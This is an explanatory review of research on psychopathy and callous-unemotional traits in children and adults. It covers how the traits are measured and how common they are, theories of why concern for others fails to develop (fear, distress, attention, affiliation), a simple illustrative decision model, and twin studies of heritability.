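# Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits as a failure to acquire concern for others despite ordinary upbringing

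## What psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits are

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, and manipulation of other people. Most measures of it also include persistent antisocial conduct. Callous-unemotional (CU) traits, the closest equivalent in children and adolescents, are shallow emotion and little guilt, empathy or concern for others. Many psychologists regard CU traits as an early form of the adult pattern. Much of the interest in the subject comes from the claim that children with these traits can come from ordinary homes and can know perfectly well that what they do is wrong and that it hurts.

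The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley shaped the modern idea of psychopathy in his book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). Crime was not central to his account. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) summarises his description of psychopaths: they feel no remorse or shame, cannot love and are rarely nervous, yet they are charming, intelligent and free of delusions. Some of them would never break the law, though they would lie, drift and use people. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare drew on Cleckley's work for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R, 1991). Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley's account did. Three of its items are juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and committing many kinds of crime.

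### How psychologists measure them

A PCL-R rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. Totals range from 0 to 40. Most researchers count 30 or more as psychopathy, and some use 25 for a milder, "subclinical" level. The items fall into two broad groups, Factor 1 (charm, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of remorse) and Factor 2 (impulsivity, aggression, irresponsibility and chronic rule-breaking).

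A person can reach the PCL-R cut-off of 30 with five items wholly absent. In principle, those five could include lack of remorse, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. Such cases will be rare because the items tend to occur together, but a high PCL-R score does not by itself prove that a person lacks concern for others.

Psychopathy is not a diagnosis in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook of American psychiatry. The closest entry is antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from behaviour.

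Clinicians assessing children start with conduct problems, meaning persistent aggression, rule-breaking, lying or theft. They diagnose conduct disorder when these problems meet set criteria. *Cultivating conscience*, a paper on treating young people with the disorder, gives the criteria from the DSM-5 diagnostic manual (2013). A child must have shown at least three of 15 listed behaviours within twelve months, with at least one in the last six months, and have real impairment at school, at work or with other people. Children can meet these criteria in very different ways. One may steal with his friends, another may lash out when he feels threatened, and a third may coolly hurt people to get what he wants.

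The DSM-5 therefore added a specifier, "with limited prosocial emotions", for children with conduct disorder who also have CU traits. The child must have shown at least two of these four features persistently for twelve months, across several relationships and settings:

- lack of remorse or guilt
- callousness, including lack of empathy
- lack of concern about performance, for instance at school
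- shallow or deficient emotion

Researchers more often use a questionnaire, the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU). It has 24 items, each scored from 0 to 3, and the child, a parent or a teacher can fill it in. It has three subscales, which are callous, uncaring and unemotional. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* (Squillaci and Benoit, 2021) reports that the total score and the callous and uncaring subscales perform well, but the unemotional subscale does not. This may be because showing little feeling is different from caring little about others.

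CU traits and conduct problems only partly overlap. Many children with conduct disorder have ordinary levels of guilt and empathy, and some young people have CU traits without conduct disorder. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes one such group, whose CU traits stayed stable but who functioned well. A sample of children diagnosed with conduct disorder misses young people who have only the traits, just as a sample of prisoners misses Cleckley's law-abiding psychopaths.

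### How common they are, and how lasting

Estimates of how many adults are psychopathic range from 0 to 21% across 16 general-population samples (11,497 people) pooled by Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues. The table gives their pooled figures and, for comparison, the prison rates they quote from the PCL-R manual.

| Group | Share counted as psychopathic |
|---|---|
| General population, all instruments | 4.5% |
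| General population, PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% |
| General population, other instruments | 5.4% |
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Employees of certain organisations | 12.9% |
| Male prisoners, PCL-R of 30 or more | 15.7% |
| Female prisoners, PCL-R of 30 or more | 10.3% |

Writers on psychopathy often cite the 1.2% figure because the PCL-R is the standard instrument. But in these studies, the choice of instrument is correlated with the type of sample. When the researchers included both in one statistical model, only the type of sample remained a significant predictor, though the instrument narrowly missed significance. The figure for employees comes from only three samples, with 668 people in total.

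A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that prevalence estimates depend heavily on the threshold for calling someone psychopathic. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, gave 682 people a general personality questionnaire and applied six definitions of psychopathy from rival models. About 0.55% were classified as psychopathic and 1.65% as subclinical. The Spanish data showed no significant sex difference, whereas the pooled data had shown a rate of 7.9% in men and 2.9% in women.

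Rates for CU traits depend just as heavily on who is in the sample. *Parenting Under Pressure* used a clinical interview to assess the specifier and found that 19% of the young people in its sample met it. That figure is not an estimate of the rate among children in general.

Most children who score high do not become psychopathic adults. The best-known evidence comes from the Pittsburgh Youth Study, which followed boys into adulthood. *Longitudinal Evidence that Psychopathy Scores in Early Adolescence Predict Adult Psychopathy* (Lynam, Caspi and colleagues, 2007) compared mothers' ratings of just over 250 participants at age 13 with interviewers' ratings at 24. The early scores still predicted the later ones, despite the eleven-year gap and the change of rater. About 9% of the sample met the criteria for a possible diagnosis at 24.

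*Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* reports that half of the 20% whom mothers rated highest at 13 qualified as psychopathic at 24. That would be 10% of the sample, but only 9% qualified in total. Even if all the psychopathic adults had come from the top fifth, they would make up about 45% of it, and some presumably came from lower down. The safest reading is that fewer than half of the high scorers qualified. A low score at 13 is a better guide to the adult outcome than a high one, since very few low scorers qualified later.

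The traits are fairly stable over shorter spans, though the correlations between one measurement and the next range from 0.27 to 0.84, according to *The Role of Callous-Unemotional Traits on Adolescent Positive and Negative Emotional Reactivity*. In *Late Childhood Interpersonal Callousness and Conduct Problem Trajectories Interact*, Hawes, Byrd and colleagues (2017) found that callousness and conduct problems between the ages of about 10 and 13 combine in predicting adult psychopathy. This is partly to be expected, because the adult measure counts antisocial conduct as well as coldness.

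### Primary and secondary variants

Two children can get the same callousness score for different reasons, so researchers use anxiety to distinguish two variants of callous-unemotional (CU) traits. They think the primary variant, CU traits with low anxiety, is more heritable. They attribute the secondary variant, CU traits with high anxiety, more to adversity. On the usual account, children who live with violence or neglect may learn to suppress their feelings, which makes them look like children who never had those feelings.

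Whether a study can tell these children apart depends on the measure it uses. The PCL-R has no item for anxiety, so an anxious adult and a fearless one can both score above 30. The DSM-5's alternative model of personality disorders requires low anxiousness for the psychopathic form of antisocial personality disorder, so an anxious offender can meet the PCL-R definition of psychopathy but not this one.

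The primary variant is the most relevant to the question of ordinary upbringing. If a child who grew up with cruelty is cold to others, the cruelty is an obvious possible explanation. Coldness is more puzzling in a child who shows little anxiety and comes from an untroubled home. Anxiety is only a rough marker of a child's history, though, so a study that uses it still has to check what the home was like.

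### Knowing and being moved

In a hypothetical case, a nine-year-old boy pushes his sister off a wall to take her place, breaking her wrist. Afterwards he can say that pushing people off walls is wrong, so he knows the rule. He can also say that she was frightened and that her arm hurts, which shows cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels.

He may know both things and still not mind. He has affective empathy if the sight of her distress distresses him, and concern if he wants her to be all right for her own sake rather than to avoid losing his supper. Affective empathy and concern usually occur together, but a person can have the first without the second. For example, someone upset by another person's crying can relieve his own distress by leaving the room. Someone who knows the rule may also feel guilt about breaking it, or may not.

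The distinction between knowing and being moved also helps define "value learning", which is coming to be moved by something oneself. When the boy learns the rule, or what his sister feels, he learns facts, including some about what other people value. A child might learn many such facts while doing very little value learning.

The claim under test is that some children lack concern for others despite having an ordinary upbringing and an intact understanding of both rules and feelings. All three conditions must hold in the same child, so a callous child with a brutal father does not fit, and neither does one who cannot recognise fear in a face.

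There seems to be fairly good evidence that psychopathic people have an intact understanding of rules. In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen notes that researchers are giving up theories of impaired moral judgement because psychopathic people seem to judge moral questions properly.

The evidence about feelings is less clear. A popular theory holds that psychopathic people have normal cognitive empathy and lack only the affective kind, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate. Some results fit this theory. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' skill at reading emotion from photographs of eyes was unrelated to their total PCL-R scores. *Dissecting empathy* reports that people in the general population with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but took their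 perspective just as well. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both kinds of empathy, with the affective deficit only slightly larger.

*Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* offers one way to reconcile these findings. Men with high PCL-R scores rated themselves lower on both concern for others and perspective-taking. The difference in perspective-taking was no longer significant when the researchers held concern constant, but the difference in concern remained when they held perspective-taking constant. Perhaps people who don't care about others put less effort into imagining their point of view. These are self-ratings, however, and the men may have misjudged or misreported their sympathies.

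### Whether psychopathy is one condition at all

*Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses an essay in which Larsen calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that scientists and the public still believe even though the evidence has refuted it. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He wants courts and prisons to stop using the diagnosis. He also thinks brain imaging fails to support the concept, since more than a hundred studies have found no consistent pattern (and reviewers of that literature have tended to overlook its null results).

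His most direct evidence is a review of empathy tests that he and his co-authors published in 2025. It covers 66 studies and 5,711 people with PCL ratings. About 89% of the tests did not show less empathy in the more psychopathic people.

Counting failed tests is a crude method because a small study can easily miss a real difference, but sample size alone doesn't explain this figure. The studies average about 87 people. If the true correlation between psychopathy and poor empathy were 0.3, a study of that size would detect it roughly four times in five. The preprint of *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, a meta-analysis of 72 articles, does report a correlation of about that size (−0.31 between psychopathy and empathy), but it used a questionnaire on which people describe their own empathy. Someone who readily admits to being callous will score low on it almost by definition, so the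 correlation may partly reflect overlap between the questionnaire and the description of psychopathy. Larsen's claim that psychopathic people do no worse than anyone else on such tests is too strong, but the deficit is plainly much harder to find than the textbook description suggests.

Some defenders of the concept reply that the tests measure the wrong thing. In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, the forensic psychologist Green argues that naming the emotion in a photograph is a poor guide to how someone acts when another person's distress is an obstacle to something he wants. She suggests that a psychopathic person may have ordinary empathy and switch it off when it suits him. This is possible and would fit the claim under test rather well, but it needs evidence of its own. Otherwise, no result on an empathy test could ever count against psychopathy.

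Green also cites recent evidence that the PCL-R helps predict reoffending and misconduct in custody, whereas Larsen denies that high scorers are significantly more likely to reoffend. Even if Green is right, this doesn't show that high scorers lack an emotion, because the checklist counts past offences, which themselves help predict future ones. Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist quoted in The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025), objects that Larsen offers no convincing alternative account of why a small number of people commit so many crimes.

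Psychopathy can also be defended without treating it as a distinct type. The psychologist Keanan Joyner, in an interview with Brice of UC Berkeley, describes it as a combination of high boldness, callousness and disinhibition. Each trait varies by degree, and "psychopath" is a convenient word for people who are very high in all three. According to Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a continuum rather than a category.

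If psychopathy is a matter of degree, much of Larsen's criticism of the diagnosis can be right without affecting the question about concern. Someone can be very low in concern and good at reading people whether or not the two belong to a single disorder. His finding that people with the diagnosis read emotions normally supports the part of the claim about intact understanding. The difficulty he raises is about the missing concern, because a rater who scores a prisoner as lacking remorse infers this from an interview and a criminal record, and people can do terrible things for reasons other than indifference. To show that concern is missing, researchers need some measure of it besides the rating that put the person in the psychopathic group.

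## Theories of how concern for others fails to develop

Psychologists have proposed several theories of why someone lacks concern for others, and they disagree about what is missing: fear of punishment, a response to other people's distress, attention, or pleasure in being close to people. Each theory explains differently how a nine-year-old who pushed his sister off a wall could know that it was wrong and that it hurt her, and still not mind. A good theory would also make the lack of concern easier to measure, because it would imply that the person is unusual in some other way, such as how he reacts to a threat or to a crying child.

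### Lykken: conscience from fear

The American psychologist David Lykken argued in 1957 that fearlessness lies behind at least one kind of primary psychopathy. In his account, parents usually teach children to behave largely by punishing them. For example, a boy hits his sister and his father shouts at him. The next time the boy raises his hand, he feels a twinge of fear and lowers it. Fear also gives children a reason to study adults. In *The Case for Parental Licensure*, Lykken (1998) draws on a theory that children adopt the values of the powerful people around them so that they can predict those people's reactions and stay out of trouble. A child who is hardly ever afraid therefore neither learns from punishment nor adopts adults' values in this way.

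On this view, fearlessness makes a child hard to bring up but does not by itself make him a psychopath. As Lykken says, not everyone who can wait calmly for a painful electric shock is a psychopath. He describes three imaginary boys. Pat is timid and affectionate, and will probably turn out well even with poor parents. Bill has an average temperament and needs average parents, or at least well-behaved friends. Mike is fearless, impulsive or aggressive, and most parents cannot cope with him, though very skilful ones sometimes can if the neighbourhood and his friends help. Lykken drew the boys as three curves on a graph of parental competence. The curves are conjecture rather than data, but they suggest how an ordinary upbringing might fail. Ordinary methods work because ordinary children fear punishment, so Mike might get the same upbringing as Bill and learn much less from it.

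Lykken's real-life example of a psychopath is Christopher Boyce, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, escaped from a high-security prison and robbed a series of banks while on the run. Boyce's father was a retired FBI agent with a large, law-abiding family. Lykken thought such cases were rare. He used the word "sociopath" for the much larger number of criminals whose temperaments are closer to average and whose parents failed to bring them up properly.

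If Lykken is right, psychopathic people should show little bodily fear when they expect something unpleasant, and they should be slow to give up behaviour that gets them punished. His first experiment fitted this, since psychopathic people's skin responded less when a buzzer warned them of a shock, as *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* describes. Not every later result agrees. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports that primary psychopaths, the group Lykken had in mind, did learn to fear a warning signal.

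Lykken also predicts that praise should work where punishment fails, since nobody denies that psychopathic people enjoy it. He thought that clever parents could teach a fearless boy to take pride in being honest or brave, and that the boy would then behave well to keep his good opinion of himself, and might even become a hero. Costello, Unterberger and colleagues (2018), in *Psychopathy and Pride*, looked for signs of this in online questionnaires from 339 American adults. Bold, fearless people who took pride in their achievements were more likely to describe themselves as inspiring leaders, but they were no more heroic and no less antisocial than the theory's critics would expect. Positive parenting made no difference to how psychopathic traits related to behaviour. This is a weak test, because the participants were in their late thirties on average and may not have remembered accurately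 how their parents treated them.

Even if all its predictions hold, Lykken's account doesn't fully explain how a child comes to care about others. Fear of punishment can explain why a child stays out of trouble, but he could stay out of trouble all his life without caring about anyone. Studying adults to predict their reactions may teach him what they value, but fear doesn't obviously make him value it himself.

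### Blair: distress as its own punishment

In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Blair proposed that children learn not to hurt others because they find their victims' distress unpleasant. Most children dislike the sound of crying and the sight of a frightened face without being taught to. After a small girl has snatched toys and heard their owners cry several times, snatching itself starts to feel bad. Eventually the mere thought of it puts her off, even if the other child is out of sight or too surprised to cry. She can learn this without an adult punishing her or even being in the room.

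If a child doesn't find other people's distress unpleasant, the crying he causes by snatching does nothing to make snatching less attractive, though he hears it and may well understand it. He can still learn from his teacher that snatching is forbidden. But he should then see the rule against hurting people much as he sees the rule against talking in class, as something that matters because adults enforce it.

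Blair's theory therefore predicts a narrower fault than Lykken's. Psychopathic people should respond weakly to other people's fear and sadness, but could respond normally to their anger. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) reviews evidence that psychopathic people are worse at recognising fear from faces, bodies and voices. The deficit for sadness is smaller and less consistent, and recognition of anger seems intact. This pattern fits Blair's theory fairly well, though recognising an emotion is different from finding it unpleasant. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these children understand feelings perfectly well.

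The deficits that Lykken and Blair propose may be connected. Marsh retells an interview in which a bank robber told Robert Hare that he did not really understand what other people meant by fear. He had noticed that bank tellers shook when he robbed them, and one had vomited on the money, but he could not see why. When Hare asked how he would feel if someone pointed a gun at him, he listed things he would do. One prisoner's story is weak evidence, but it illustrates how someone who feels little fear might fail to respond to it in others. The psychologist Patrick Sylvers makes much the same connection in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Fear Deficit a Harbinger of Future Psychopaths?*, saying that a fearless child is unmoved both by his parents' discipline and by the reaction of a playmate he has hurt.

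Blair's theory comes closer than Lykken's to explaining concern for others, but perhaps doesn't fully explain it, since a child who dislikes the sound of crying can leave the room. The theory explains fairly well why an ordinary boy wouldn't push his sister off a wall, but less well why he would run for help if she fell off by herself.

### Newman: threats that go unnoticed

Lykken and Blair both think an emotional response is weak or absent. The American psychologist Joseph Newman thinks the response is there, but that psychopathic people don't attend to the things that would set it off. Most people pursuing a goal still notice when something goes wrong at the edge of their attention, and they stop to reconsider. A psychopathic person who has fixed on a goal carries on. Newman calls this a failure of "response modulation". On his account, the boy on the wall was focused on getting to the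 top and didn't attend to his sister's frightened face because it was irrelevant to that goal.

Unlike the other two accounts, this one predicts that the deficit should depend on the task. The person's fear should be normal when he has to watch the threat, but weak when he is watching something else. He should also overlook information that is irrelevant to what he is doing, even if it has no emotional content.

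*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* reports that psychopathic people produced a wide range of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try to feel something. The paper distinguishes between what such people cannot feel and what they do not feel in daily life. It describes the result as generally consistent with Newman's model but does not endorse the model. The result would also fit Green's suggestion that psychopathic people can switch their empathy off, and it counts against theories that they lack these emotional responses.

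But indifference may also cause inattention. People tend to notice what matters to them, and a boy who doesn't care about his sister has little reason to look at her face. If psychopathic people overlook only other people's suffering, then their indifference causes their inattention, not the reverse as Newman proposes. His explanation is much more plausible if, as it predicts, they overlook everything outside the task, including unemotional information.

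### Kochanska: two routes to conscience

The theories of Lykken, Blair and Newman all start from something unpleasant that fails to affect the child. None of them gives affection a large role, though many fearless children seem to learn to behave through it. The best evidence for this comes from Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, who studied conscience in toddlers by observing their behavior.

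*Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes how researchers measure guilt and conduct in children. To measure guilt, an experimenter shows a child an object that is special to her and gets him to promise to be careful with it. She has rigged it to fall apart in his hands. When it does, she expresses mild regret and waits a minute while observers note whether he looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises. She later brings back a "mended" object and reassures him. To measure conduct, researchers leave a child alone with attractive toys that his mother has told him not to touch, a boring chore, or a game that he can win only by cheating.

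Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, studied 103 children aged two and three, then retested 99 of them at four and 90 at five. Among children who had been fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. Among those who had been fearless, a secure attachment to the mother and her responsiveness predicted a stronger conscience at both four and five. The overall pattern was weaker at five.

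According to Kochanska, a mild telling-off makes a fearful child anxious enough to remember the lesson, but not so anxious that he can think of nothing else. A fearless child barely notices the telling-off. His mother could raise the pressure until he does, but by then he would probably be angry with her, and angry children tend to blame the parent rather than themselves. A relationship that the child enjoys can work instead. If he likes being with his mother and she responds to him, he may go along with her wishes willingly. Kochanska and Aksan regard this willingness as the earliest form of conscience. In one of their samples, children who had a warm, cooperative relationship with their mothers in the first two years enjoyed their company more in the third, and this enjoyment predicted better conduct at about five.

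These findings partly support Lykken. Fearful toddlers showed more guilt, and they became more anxious while doing something wrong, which helped explain their better conduct. But children whose mothers relied on force and threats showed less guilt, when one might expect them to show more if fear of punishment fully explained guilt.

This evidence has several limits. *Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children* (2000) reports a check that measured fearfulness by the skin's electrical response, but it used the same children, so it can't show that the result holds in others. The children also came from ordinary families, and a fearless toddler in such a sample is very different from a child with severe CU traits. Fearfulness was not very stable either. Correlations between ages ranged from roughly 0.2 to the mid-0.4s, which fits poorly with any theory that treats it as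 a lasting trait. And most of the conduct tests have no victim. A child who leaves a forbidden toy alone has internalized a rule, but this is little evidence of whether he cares how other people feel. Kochanska and Aksan themselves found that guilt and rule-following are separate, only moderately correlated parts of conscience.

### Waller and Wagner: low fear and little pleasure in closeness

Kochanska's two routes suggest that children who can take neither should be at greatest risk. The psychologists Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner built their Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model on this combination. Affiliation means the wish for company and closeness that comes from enjoying them.

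Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*, explain how low fear and low affiliation are each thought to hinder concern for others. A child with low fear learns too little from punishment, danger, and other people's anger and distress, so he is slow to grasp that his behaviour does harm. A child with low affiliation gets little pleasure from smiles, cuddles and shared games, so he starts fewer of them and has fewer chances to become fond of people and practise looking after them. Researchers can look for both tendencies in babies. Broussard and colleagues measured fear partly by having an experimenter put on four increasingly frightening masks. For affiliation, observers rated how the child responded to people, on a scale whose lowest point describes a baby who treats people no differently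 from objects.

The model predicts that low fear and low affiliation each raise the risk of CU traits, and that together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. According to Broussard and colleagues, a handful of studies have found this added effect. They also acknowledge that the evidence on fear is mixed. Some studies found no direct link between low fear and CU traits, and some found more CU traits in more fearful children. Most tests followed preschoolers for only a year or two and relied on questionnaires, so a parent's impression that a child is cold may have shaped the ratings of both the supposed cause and the effect.

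According to *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model*, Waller and Wagner think that an inherited temperament both interacts with the care a child receives and shapes it. For example, a baby who rarely smiles back may get fewer smiles. Harshness can then make things worse. Perhamus, Ostrov and Murray-Close (2025) explain in *Parenting and Peer Victimization in the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* that, in the STAR model, harshness accustoms the child to threats and gives him an example of aggression to copy. In the ESCAPE-AL model, which deals with the secondary variant, harshness also gives the child an example to copy, but if it goes on for long it can overwhelm an unusually sensitive child until he shuts down emotionally.

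*Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* (Fanti, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2024) tested a related sequence in a five-year Spanish study that began with 2,467 young children. Fearless children received less positive parenting and then more punishment, and this predicted CU traits and later conduct problems. The largest indirect route, however, ran from fearlessness through CU traits to conduct problems without involving parenting. Both findings complicate the idea of an ordinary home, since one sibling can get much less warmth than another from the same parents because of how he responds to it.

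The step from enjoying people to caring about them remains the least explained part of the STAR model. Someone can love company for what he gets out of it. Presumably a child who enjoys his sister's company pays more attention to her and comes to care what happens to her, but it is unclear how this happens and why it sometimes doesn't.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers, offered purely as an illustration, can show how fear and concern affect behaviour differently. A child is deciding whether to take another child's toy. The value of taking it is:

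gain − (chance caught × penalty × sensitivity to punishment) − (weight on distress × distress)

Let the gain be 1, the penalty 3 and the owner's distress 3. The chance that an adult catches the child is 0.5 when someone is watching and 0 when nobody is. Leaving the toy is worth 0, so the child takes it whenever the total for taking it is above 0.

| Learner | Sensitivity to punishment | Weight on distress | Value when watched | Value when alone |
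|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Without concern | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Without concern, and insensitive to punishment | 0.3 | 0 | +0.55 | +1 |

The ordinary learner leaves the toy whether or not an adult is watching. The learner who lacks only concern leaves it when an adult is watching and takes it otherwise. The learner who lacks concern and is also insensitive to punishment takes it either way. A child who is insensitive to punishment but cares about distress leaves the toy in both situations, because with a punishment sensitivity of 0.3 and a weight of 0.5 on distress, taking it is worth −0.95 when watched and −0.5 when alone. In this model, fearlessness doesn't lead a child to take the toy as long as concern is present.

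When an adult is watching, a penalty just above 2 is enough to deter the learner who lacks only concern for others. The penalty has to exceed about 6.7 to deter the insensitive learner, and in a real family Kochanska would expect anger and resentment long before punishment became that harsh.

A reward can change the insensitive learner's behavior without giving him any concern for others. Suppose a watching adult gives him a reward worth 1 for leaving the toy. Leaving it is now worth 1 and taking it is worth 0.55, so he leaves it. When he is alone, there is no reward for leaving it and taking it is worth 1, so he takes it. An adult in the room could not tell him from the ordinary learner, because the two behave differently only when nobody is watching.

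The model leaves out most of what the four theories are about. Its weights are fixed, whereas the theories are meant to explain where such weights come from and how a lack of fear might keep the weight on distress low. It doesn't include attention, so it can't represent Newman's child, whose sensitivity would drop while he reached for the toy and recover afterwards. It also doesn't distinguish concern from discomfort at the sight of tears, though a child who merely dislikes seeing someone cry could take the toy after its owner had gone home.

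Finally, the reward here changes only one decision, and Lykken hoped it could do more. A boy whose parents praise him often enough for leaving toys alone may come to think of himself as honest, and then leave them alone when no one is watching because he would be ashamed to do otherwise. He would pass the test that the insensitive learner fails, but he might still not care whether the other child was upset.

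## Twin studies of callous-unemotional traits

Lykken's imaginary Mike was born fearless, and the STAR model begins with a baby who is hard to frighten and takes little pleasure in company. Both theories assume that children differ in these ways partly because of their genes. If so, CU traits should be heritable, meaning that a good share of the differences between children in a population should be associated with genetic differences. Psychologists have mostly tested this with twins, who grow up in the same home at the same time.

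### How the twin method works

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in callousness than fraternal twins are, the extra likeness presumably comes from their extra shared genes.

Researchers use this comparison to divide the differences between children into three parts. Heritability is the genetic part. Shared environment is anything else that makes twins raised together alike, such as their neighbourhood or how their parents generally treat children. Non-shared environment is whatever makes them differ, including friends, illnesses, luck and measurement error.

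Suppose that callousness scores correlate at 0.73 in identical twins and 0.39 in fraternal twins (the figures are invented but realistic). The identical twins' correlation reflects the whole genetic part plus the shared environment. The fraternal twins' correlation reflects half the genetic part plus the shared environment. The gap between the two correlations is therefore half the genetic part, and the rest follows:

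- heritability = 2 × (0.73 − 0.39) = 0.68
- shared environment = 0.73 − 0.68 = 0.05
- non-shared environment = 1 − 0.73 = 0.27

Researchers now fit statistical models instead of doing this by hand, but the answers are usually close.

This calculation uses the whole range of children, most of whom are not especially callous. Extreme-group analysis, which the behavioural geneticists DeFries and Fulker devised, starts instead with the highest-scoring children and measures how far their twins fall back towards the average. In *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds* (2013), Humayun, Kahn and colleagues selected children in the top 10% for CU traits whose anxiety was not high. On average, the identical twins of these children were 73% as far above the population mean as the selected children, while the fraternal twins were 35% as far above it. Doubling the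 difference gives a "group heritability" of 0.76.

Group heritability measures what share of the gap between the extreme group's average and everyone else's is associated with genes. It can differ from ordinary heritability. For example, differences among ordinary children could be largely genetic, while the most callous children had mostly become so because of some rare misfortune. Group heritability would then be low.

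### Callous children who misbehave, and others who do

Essi Viding and her colleagues applied extreme-group analysis to British seven-year-olds in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins at the end of their first school year. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) lists the resulting estimates, including a group heritability of 0.67 for extreme CU traits. Viding's team then divided the children with the most antisocial behaviour by whether they also had extreme CU traits. The group heritability of antisocial behaviour was 0.81 in those who did and 0.30 in those who did not.

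The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that callous children misbehave because of their genes and other children because of their surroundings. The groups contained only 234 and 210 selected children. The 95% interval around the heritability estimate of 0.81 runs from 0.50 to 1.12, and the one around 0.30 runs from −0.10 to 0.70, though a true heritability must lie between 0 and 1. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent puts the difference in heritability anywhere from about 0 to about 1. There probably is a difference, but its size is very uncertain. When researchers repeated the comparison in the same cohort at age nine, the figures were 0.75 and 0.53, or 0.71 and 0.36 in an analysis that included hyperactivity.

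Tuvblad and colleagues also list a less well-known result that may matter more for the question of concern. Extreme CU traits were at least as heritable in children without much antisocial behaviour (0.80) as in children with a lot of it (0.68), though the intervals are again wide. So these children probably inherit more than a tendency to get into trouble.

### Following the same twins to sixteen

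Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 twin pairs from the same British cohort. Mothers rated the twins' callous-unemotional traits at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. The researchers used these ratings to estimate each child's starting level and rate of change. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in starting level and 43.6% of the variation in rate of change.

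The 76.5% estimate is higher than the heritability at any single age, which ranged from 49% to 66%, because the model uses all four ratings to estimate the starting level. A mother's one-off errors therefore partly cancel out. Both methods are valid, but anyone comparing heritabilities across studies should check which one the researchers used.

Callous-unemotional traits can change even though they are heritable. Genes seem to influence which children become more or less callous as they grow up, and these genes seem mostly different from those that influence their starting level. Of the 43.6% heritability of change, 40.2 percentage points were specific to change. Takahashi and colleagues speculate that the genes behind the starting level affect emotional reactivity and the wish for company, while others affect abilities that mature in adolescence, such as planning and sensitivity to what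 people think. These abilities might help a callous teenager understand other people better, or only help him hide his indifference.

### Where the shared home does seem to matter

In summaries of this research, the shared environment usually has little or no effect. The estimates at single ages are less consistent. The table gives them to the nearest percentage point.

| Study | Age | Rater | Genetic | Shared | Non-shared |
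|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvblad and colleagues, Sweden | 5 | Preschool teacher | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| Takahashi and colleagues, England and Wales | 7 | Mother | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Same twins | 9 | Mother | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Same twins | 12 | Mother | 56% | 20% | 25% |
| Same twins | 16 | Mother | 58% | 25% | 17% |

At 9, 12 and 16, between a fifth and a third of the variation in the British children came from shared environment, meaning non-genetic influences that made twins alike. These influences had no lasting effect on a child's level or direction of change. They may have been real but temporary, such as a bad year at home. They may also reflect the mother's mood or standards in the year she filled in both twins' questionnaires. Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, gave a longer questionnaire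 to parents of 5,092 pairs at 16 and found similar results, with heritability of 0.58 and shared environment of 0.26 for a general CU factor. The twins came from the same cohort, so this is not independent confirmation. Henry's team also found that most of the genetic influence on unemotional scores was separate from the influence on callous and uncaring scores, which is another reason to doubt that showing little feeling and caring little are the same thing.

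The most striking exception is a Swedish study by Tuvblad and colleagues, in which preschool teachers rated 1,189 five-year-olds. The shared environment accounted for almost twice as much of the variation in CU traits as genes did. That estimate may be inflated, because the same teacher rated both twins in 85% of the pairs. A teacher who judges children harshly will tend to rate both twins as callous whether they are identical or fraternal, and her harshness then shows up in the calculation as shared environment.

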